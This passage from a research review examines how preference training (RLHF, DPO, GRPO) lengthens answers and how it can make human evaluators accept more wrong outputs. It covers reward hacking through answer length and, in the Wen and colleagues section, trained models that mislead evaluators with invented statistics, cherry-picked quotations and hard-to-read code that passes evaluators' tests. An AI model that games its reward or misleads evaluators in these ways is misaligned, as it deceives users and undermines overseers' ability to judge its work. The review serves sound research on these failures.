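So the judge was responding to more than word count. But repetition is an obvious fault, and a judge could penalize it while still being impressed by less obvious padding. Information mass also doesn't measure truth. The longer of the two wrong answers about the colliding carts has more information mass because it explains why options B and C are wrong, yet it reaches the same false conclusion. And defining desirability as independent of length excludes by definition the competing explanation that length makes an answer seem more correct than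 it is.

Raters can reasonably prefer a longer answer when it is more informative. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, concedes that a thorough explanation with evidence normally deserves a higher rating than a brief, vague one. Removing all correlation between reward and length may therefore be the wrong goal.

We can't tell the two explanations apart from raters' choices alone. One rater may value the extra facts in a long answer, while another can't follow them but assumes that anyone who writes so much must know the subject. If both pick the longer answer in the same pairs, their data are identical and train the same reward model. More pairs of the same kind would not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions fit the same preference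 data however large the sample, and that features such as length are partly informative about quality. A test of link 2 therefore also has to measure what raters believe.

The study by Mikhailov and colleagues comes close to such a measure, because its annotators judged truthfulness and overall quality separately. They rated 72% of pairs equal in truthfulness but only 14% equal in overall quality, so in at least 58% of pairs they preferred one answer overall without finding it more truthful. But these annotators had instructions to check facts and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. They also seem to have judged truthfulness differently across languages, since the share of pairs they rated equally truthful ranged from 28% in Yoruba to 99% in Spanish.

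The closest evidence for the competence explanation is about tone. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, as if they knew the subject well. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found factual errors in |
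|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Complex language had no such effect, so not everything that sounds expert misleads raters. The researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. Even so, the two counts move in opposite directions, which is hard to explain unless assertive wording made the crowdworkers less likely to notice errors. Stated confidence had a similar effect on readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

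It is still unclear whether length works in the same way. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so tone and length partly changed together. Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores (0.68), so preference training could increase it. Hosking and colleagues offer tentative evidence of this. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model that had not, though the two models differ in many other ways.

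A preference for long answers could also cause misplaced confidence in their accuracy, instead of resulting from it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply to a different prompt. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor opinion of the reply seems to have affected their judgement of its accuracy. In the same way, a rater who likes a long answer for its detail might come to think it more accurate.

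## Training on length alone: what it reproduced

Researchers had known since OpenAI's summarization study that RLHF tends to make answers longer, but few had asked how much of RLHF's benefit came from the extra length. In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues rewarded answers only for their length, and AI judges preferred the resulting answers about as often as those from ordinary RLHF.

### Reward and length in three datasets

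The researchers used three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons in which human raters chose between answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies written by a language model. In each pair, one prompt encouraged a helpful reply and the other an unhelpful one. Nobody compared the RLCD replies, and only WebGPT has raters in the usual sense.

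For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it for RLHF on a small open model, Meta's Llama 7B.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
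| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlation is calculated among eight answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't arise merely because some questions call for longer answers. Answers after RLHF would probably have been longer without a limit of about 256 tokens, which the trained Stack model evidently reached almost every time.

On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer answer predicted raters' choices 55.7% of the time, and the reward model was not much better at 61.5%. The difference was larger on Stack (59.6% against 70%) and RLCD (63.1% against 80%), so those reward models had learned more besides length.

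Singhal and colleagues calculated the share in the last row by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after RLHF within each band. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and divided the result by the overall gain in reward. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers received hardly any more reward than the starting model's answers of similar length.

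The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the starting model's WebGPT answers were as long as the trained model's, which left little to compare. The researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the two models' WebGPT answers closer in length. The share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came with extra length. Stack may differ partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

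### A reward that measured only length

For the next experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer's score depends only on its length. The score is highest, at 1, when the answer hits the target length, and falls the further the answer is above or below it. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

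Singhal and colleagues then had AI judges compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts per dataset. No people judged the answers. The judges were twelve simulated raters built on three OpenAI models, including GPT-4. They came from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%.

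The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

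On WebGPT, ordinary RLHF beat an even split by 8 points, and RLHF using only the length formula beat it by 6. On the other two datasets, the length formula gained slightly more than ordinary RLHF. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between the two kinds of RLHF could be chance.

But training for length must have changed something else about the answers too, because longer answers didn't always win more often. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern was the same on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which the starting model rarely writes, so the trained model had to reach its target length with more descriptive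 text. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer but won less often, which fits this explanation.

The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the original reward models had learned only length. On WebGPT, the two kinds of RLHF reached similar win rates with answers of very different lengths, so they may have improved the answers in different ways. But a formula that ignores content did about as well as the original reward models, so such win rates are weak evidence that a reward model has learned to recognize quality.

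Answers grew longer under DPO as well as under RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO raised the average length to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### How a small preference becomes a large change

On WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, while the reward's correlation with length was 0.72. These numbers are not directly comparable, because a correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, not how much it rises per word. A reward that added the same tiny bonus for each word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1.

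A reward model can follow length more consistently than raters do because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently reward models ranked each training pair. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, which suggests that the models could not learn what determined the raters' choices. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs that a model confidently got right, and the shorter one in pairs that it confidently got wrong. The models seem to have relied on a minority of easy pairs in which length predicted the choice.

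Training the policy can then enlarge the preference further. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective given earlier, the policy weights the starting model's answers by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the KL weight. The average length of its answers is therefore

average of (length × exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

where both averages run over the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the starting model's average length gives

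change in average length = Cov(length, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove this result for any measurable feature of an answer that has an upper and a lower limit. They apply it to agreement with users' beliefs. Applying it to length is an inference, but a straightforward one, because developers limit how long an answer can be.

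If the rewards differ little compared with β, then exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes much simpler:

change in average length ≈ Cov(length, r) / β

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Raters care only about length, and only slightly, so that an answer with a 50-word advantage wins 52.5% of comparisons. The log odds of 52.5% are 0.1, or 0.002 per word, so the reward is 0.002 times the length. Its covariance with length is 0.002 times the variance of length, which is 50² = 2,500. With β = 0.1,

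new average length = 200 + 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 250 words

The simple formula is exact in this case because multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential function of length shifts the curve without changing its width.

The average answer is now longer than 84% of the starting model's answers. The raters hardly benefit, since they would choose the new model's answer over the old one's only about 52.5% of the time. They pick the longer of two randomly drawn answers about 53% of the time, which is a weaker bias than the skew in any of the three real datasets. If they picked the longer answer 55.7% of the time, as on WebGPT, the average would rise by about 100 words instead of 50.

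The spread in length of the starting model's answers matters even more than the raters' bias, because the formula contains the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 25 words instead of 50, the average would rise by only 12.5 words. Training raises the probability of the longer answers the model already writes, so it has little effect on the average when all the model's answers are about the same length.

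The effect of a KL weight (β) of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore produce different policies if their scores are on different scales.

### How well the rule fits real training

The rule predicts that tripling the KL weight should cut the growth in length to a third. Singhal and colleagues' run with the stronger penalty provides a rough check. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, well below a third, but on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The results may differ from the prediction because training stops before it reaches the exact solution, rewards don't rise in a straight line with length, and a single run can vary by chance. The rule is more useful for predicting whether answers will grow than by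 how much.

Its predictions about whether answers get longer or shorter have been more accurate. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the best reply. Its rewards correlated with length at about −0.3, and RLHF with this reward model did not make answers longer. So whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers depends on what it rewards.

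Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers for high reward makes them more or less likely to agree with the user. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers received higher rewards on average. They then sampled several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from a larger sample made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreement had received higher rewards, and less likely to agree on the rest.

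They also warn that averages can mislead when training optimises strongly for reward, because the few highest-scoring answers then matter most. So a few very high-scoring short answers could make a model more concise even if its long answers score higher on average.

Reward models can also be wrong about kinds of answers that are rare in their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In the human preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but RLHF doubled the length of the model's summaries. This happened even though the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, each trained from a different random starting point, which should have reduced any growth caused by a quirk of one reward model.

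In the same study, RLHF on conversations raised the share of replies formatted as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues say such changes arise because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those that raters compared, where all the reward models may make the same mistake. We can't use the covariance rule to check whether the reward reflects what raters would have chosen, because the rule takes the reward as given. When the researchers instead rewarded summaries for factual consistency with the source text, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

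### Were the longer answers better?

Perhaps RLHF made answers longer because longer answers were more useful, which the covariance rule can't rule out.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to separate the effect of length on rewards from that of better content. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one property, such as length, and leave everything else alone. But GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos. The researchers therefore had it rewrite each new version to undo the intended change, and compared the rewards of the two rewrites rather than using the original answer. Both rewrites should contain similar unwanted changes, which cancel out in the comparison.

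With this method, length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The correlations that Singhal and colleagues found may also be partly due to better content in the longer answers, although Reber and colleagues tested different reward models. Their method also depends on how well GPT-4o can change an answer's length without changing its content, which is hard to do and to check.

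In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) are more critical of reward models. They argue that these models wrongly treat length as something people want, and that the longer answers they encourage don't add a corresponding amount of helpful information.

Singhal and colleagues' attempts to limit length provide more direct evidence on whether the extra text was necessary. In one WebGPT run, they rescaled the rewards by their recent average and spread. This cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, yet the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. The starting model's answers averaged 100 tokens and won only 42%. So RLHF improved the answers in the judges' view, but most of the added length made no measurable difference. On RLCD, rescaling cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, and the answers won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary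 RLHF. The extra text there may have been more useful, or the weaker training may have prevented other improvements.

The researchers also changed the preference data so that the preferred answer was longer about as often as it was shorter. This comes close to the test of link 3 that removes length from the reward and changes nothing else. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and RLHF produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. These answers beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On this dataset, therefore, answers could improve without getting longer, and they stopped getting longer when reward no longer rose with length.

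Balancing the data worked less well elsewhere. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 and answers still grew, from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. Balancing also discarded some pairs, so having less data may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Later methods try to remove the effect of length from the reward while keeping more of the other information in it.

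More recent training runs suggest that much of the growth is still avoidable. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied RLHF to Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. Its score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 77.2 to 90.6, and its average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers reduced the reward for answers that were long compared with others to the same prompt, the score reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens.

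Hu and colleagues compared open models before and after DPO, and the trained versions kept part of their advantage when the judge compared answers of similar length. Preference training can therefore both improve answers and lengthen them, and a higher win rate doesn't measure how much of the added text was useful.

It also doesn't show whether the added text is true. One WebGPT prompt that Singhal and colleagues reproduce asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The starting model answered in a few words and wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then added about 150 words of explanation. Some of the explanation was correct, but it attributed the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals, when the magnet actually attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. A judge would be right to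 prefer the longer answer, but a reader who trusted all of it would learn something false. The study did not measure how often this happened, or how much of the longer answers people would have believed.

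## Repeated rounds of training and growing answers

A single round of training moves a model towards the longer of the answers it already writes. If developers then rank the new model's answers and train again, the second round starts from those longer answers. Several research groups have run this cycle, usually with an AI judge or reward model in place of human raters, and their experiments are the closest so far to a self-reinforcing loop.

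### Three rounds of DPO

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, started with OpenChat-3.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They repeated four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores both.
3. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one, however small the difference.
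4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

In the first round, the researchers used ready-made answers from a public dataset instead of the model's own. In every round, DPO measured the policy's changes relative to the previous round's model, not the original one.

They then compared the models' answers to 805 test prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which averaged about 2,000 characters. GPT-4 Turbo also served as the judge. The table gives the raw win rates and the length-controlled ones, which estimate what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long.

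| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| After round 1 | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| After round 3 | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| After round 3, with a length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

The paper's text gives the length-controlled rate after three ordinary rounds as 12%, but its results table gives 45.5%. The 12 is presumably the gap, in percentage points, between the raw and length-controlled rates.

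With the penalty, which applied from the second round on, answers stayed at about their first-round length and the length-controlled win rate still rose by 21 points. By this measure, the model could improve without the extra 3,500 characters. Repeated training did less well on other tests. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, the model scored 22.1% after one round of DPO, 18.1% after three ordinary rounds and 20.7% after three rounds with the penalty. Its accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 72% to 66% over the three rounds with the penalty.

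In one published example, the model was asked why the Moon is visible by day. After three ordinary rounds of training, it listed its reasons and summarized them, then did both again. It suggested three times that a full Moon is easy to see by day, although a full Moon is opposite the Sun and rises around sunset. The model trained with the penalty wrote a much shorter answer without the repetition, but it made the same mistake and added that the Moon is easiest to see by day near new Moon, when it is practically invisible.

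### Ranking answers that are nearly alike

Part of the growth may come from training a model on its own answers. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one round on a fixed set of prompts, using the same reward model to rank the answers each time. The trained model wrote an average of 1,623 characters when the training answers came from other models, and 2,198 when they were its own. Further rounds made the growth worse.

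Shen and colleagues' explanation is that a model's own answers to a prompt are too similar to rank reliably. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86 when the model had written both, and 0.64 when they came from other models. DPO still pushes the two apart, and they hypothesize that this makes answers longer and less informative.

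Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because random ranking mistakes would favour short answers as often as long ones. A reward model with a slight length bias could make long answers win more often, since length would decide many near-ties and the third step of the cycle records a narrow win in the same way as a clear one.

The results in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) fit this account. A model judged its own answers, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for training made answers longer each round. The researchers therefore chose the shortest of the answers that scored close to the top, and rejected the longest of those that scored close to the bottom. Over four rounds, average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from the original model's 23% to 39%. This doesn't prove that near-ties had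 caused the growth, because favouring short answers in near-ties could also offset a length bias in the other pairs.

DPO itself may also favour length. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO's objective is more sensitive to the less probable answer in a pair. They argue that DPO therefore acts mainly on the longer answer, making it more probable if it was chosen and less probable if it was rejected. Making a long answer less probable need not lead the model to write short ones. But this imbalance appears only when one measures sensitivity to the probabilities themselves. Training works with their logarithms, and the two answers have equal weight in the formula that Shen and colleagues give for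 its updates, so the effect may be weaker than the derivation suggests.

Shen and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to pairs in which the previous round's model assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. Because shorter texts tend to be more probable, this works partly as an indirect length penalty. With the Mistral model, it produced answers of 2,423 characters and a length-controlled win rate of 29.6%. An earlier project that used ordinary repeated DPO with the same model, dataset and reward model had reached 2,736 characters and 26.4%. Shen and colleagues also found that answers generally grew less when training started from a stronger model.

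### When growth continues and when it stops

The exact solution of the RLHF objective also shows what repetition adds. One round weights each answer's probability by exp(r/β). If the next round measures change from the new model and the rewards stay the same, the same factor applies again. After k rounds, the probability of an answer is proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(k × r / β)

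Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore lead to the same model as one round with β = 0.033, a much weaker KL penalty than any single round applies. If every round instead penalized change from the original model, the ideal result would be the same each time, and answers would stop getting longer after the first round.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) provides some indirect support for this reasoning, though its figures measure the quality of answers rather than their length. With ordinary repeated DPO, the length-controlled win rate peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. When the researchers measured change from an average of earlier models instead, the win rate reached 31.6% in the third round.

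How much answers grow in each round depends on the reward. In the invented example from the previous section, where each extra word adds 0.002 to the reward and β is 0.1, one round raised the average from 200 words to 250. It left the standard deviation at 50 words, so the second and third rounds each add another 50 words.

Now suppose that the bonus for an extra word starts at 0.002 for a 200-word answer, shrinks steadily to zero at 300 words and becomes a penalty beyond that:

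r = −0.00001 × (length − 300)²

In this case the average after k rounds is 200 / (2 + k) words short of 300. The average rises less each round because the bonus shrinks and the answers become more alike in length, which leaves less variation to select from.

The table compares these two cases with two others. In one, the bonus is constant, but the standard deviation stays at a quarter of the average, so lengths vary more as answers grow. In the other, the standard deviation is constant, but the bonus grows by 20% after each round, as it might if long answers strengthened raters' preference for length.

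| Average length in words | Constant bonus | Bonus fades to zero at 300 words | Constant bonus, growing spread | Bonus grows by 20% per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After round 1 | 250 | 233 | 250 | 250 |
| After round 2 | 300 | 250 | 328 | 310 |
| After round 3 | 350 | 260 | 463 | 382 |

The growing spread produces the fastest increase in length, although the bias in that column stays constant. So even accelerating growth doesn't prove that a bias is getting stronger.

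People's preference for length seems to level off, so the column with the fading bonus is probably the most realistic for human raters. But a reward model may not learn where the preference ends if its training data contain few very long answers. The answers from Liu, Zhou and colleagues' model nearly tripled in length between the first and third rounds, so if their reward model had an ideal length, it was probably far above 2,000 characters.

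### Online training

Newer methods often have no separate rounds. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt at each training step, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The answers being compared therefore always come from a recent version of the model.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with a fixed reward model, answers also grew longer throughout ordinary GRPO training. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answers to one set of prompts grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while their score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. When the researchers scaled down the reward for long answers, length rose at first, then fell as the improvement in reward levelled off.

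Answers eventually stop growing when the reward is correctness, as in mathematics problems that a program can check. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO pushes towards longer answers only while a model's correct answers are longer on average than its incorrect ones. With a reward model trained on preferences, growth may not stop, because the reward model may go on rewarding length that adds nothing.

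Developers of deployed systems now take precautions against this. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that handles 116 million requests a month within one company. They encountered "verbosity hacking" in training and addressed it with a stronger KL penalty and a length penalty based on a larger model's answers to the same prompts. During GRPO, the average answer on a Russian version of Arena-Hard fell from 1,332 to 1,261 tokens, while the score rose from 92.5 to 95.3.

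### A fixed bias or a growing one

Liu, Zhou and colleagues used no human raters in their cycle. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's rankings and stayed the same while the answers grew longer, so no rater could become more confident between rounds and let that influence the next ranking. The effect of a fixed bias accumulated, but the bias itself could strengthen only if the judge also changed.

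In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the judge did change, because the model scored its own answers and each new version became the next judge. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round of DPO and 2,552 after two. But the second round used 6,942 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first, and the extra training could explain the larger increase. The researchers did not measure whether the judge's length bias had grown. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs, but that doesn't show whether the bias changed, since people often prefer longer answers too.

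*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed judge with a changing one. Both runs began with a model whose answers averaged 1,409 characters. With a fixed reward model as the judge, the average was 1,418 after one round and 1,709 after four. The other run used the model's own implicit reward, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer. Its answers averaged 2,412 characters after four rounds, even though the KL weight was ten times as high.

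One would expect this if the judge's bias grew along with the model's, but the two judges may have had different biases from the start. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the answers an implicit reward picked were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. A bias of that size could lengthen answers quickly without getting any stronger. To test whether the bias grows, researchers could have the judge from every round rank the same pairs of answers, matched for content. If later judges preferred the longer answers more strongly, that would show the bias was growing. Longer answers from the model would not be enough to show this, because a constant bias could also produce them.

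New preference data can increase length as well. When Tsymboi and colleagues added comparisons from their own company to the reward model's training data, answers to internal prompts averaged 362 tokens instead of 286 and scored slightly lower. They suspect the reward model picked up superficial style preferences from the new comparisons, but they did not test whether reading a model's long answers had given anyone those preferences.

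Retraining the reward model can also correct its mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people's true preferences and training a new reward model to imitate it in each round. Over the rounds, the policy exploited the learned reward model's errors less, with little further improvement after the third. Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable option, although it limited how far the policy could improve. This suggests that fresh comparisons could correct a reward model that scores very long answers too highly, but only if the raters noticed the padding. The simulation also kept the gold standard fixed, whereas real raters might come to like padding.

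## Training on people's approval and the errors people then make

Repeated training can lengthen answers without anyone reading them, but links 4 and 5 depend on people. They concern whether readers trust a trained model's wrong answers more, and whether their approval is then used in training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people accept more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF. After withdrawing a ChatGPT update in April 2025, OpenAI described how users' approval can be used in training.

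### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which was correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 answered the questions, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs.

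For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

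The researchers hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers to questions and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to judge the programs. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that it was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

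| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's real accuracy barely changed.

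These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs, because approving a correct output lowers the evaluators' error rate and approving a wrong one raises it. If the model's accuracy had stayed the same, evaluators would have accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 after training, and no more correct ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they would have accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct one. With the other reward model, they would have accepted 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones. Their error rate in that case was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

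Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on its programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates also rose for most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the task and reward).

Evaluators were also more confident in wrong outputs after the model was trained. They more often reported 100% confidence in wrong answers about the passages and 75% confidence in wrong programs. But the payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as true probabilities.

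The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. So the increase in accepted errors depended on what training rewarded and was not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

### What made the errors convincing

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' comments to identify several things that made wrong answers persuasive. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. In one example, it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The trained model's fallacies were harder to spot, and it argued more consistently than the original model, which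 sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them harder to follow and had to rely on testing.

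Answer length is not among these features. Wen and colleagues do mention wordiness as one reason people approve flawed answers. But in their overview of earlier research, they classify the long answers in Singhal and colleagues' study as reward hacking (gaining reward without doing what the developers wanted) that did not mislead people. Singhal and colleagues used AI judges, so their experiment couldn't show whether the long answers misled people.

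### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Training cut each passage to about 480 tokens. According to a check with GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could reward an argument that sounded right but could not check it against the text. An invented quotation might therefore score as high as a real one.

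When Chandna and colleagues reran the original study's training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. After these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

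In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. This run contradicts that, because reward hacking, as they define it, disappeared even though the text was still missing. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed too. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that guesses but argues better could still mislead people, even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

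The faults in the programming task were less severe. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The token limit also left little room for people to favor programs because they were long.

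Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also argued that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had neither prompted the models to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded them for it.

An experiment with deliberately weak supervision is reasonable, but the original paper described its method as standard RLHF and, as Chandna and colleagues point out, did not mention these restrictions. The reward model also imitates weak human supervision imperfectly, because a person with three minutes can look up at least some of the quotations, as the study's evaluators could, but the reward model could look up none.

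The critique does not undermine the measurements of how people judged the outputs, which show that they accepted more errors from the trained models. It does raise doubt about how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The results are most relevant when raters can't check an answer and the model can't find the right one, which can also happen without faults in the code. For link 4, the study supports the claim that training can increase misplaced confidence, but it provides no evidence that longer answers caused this.

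### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

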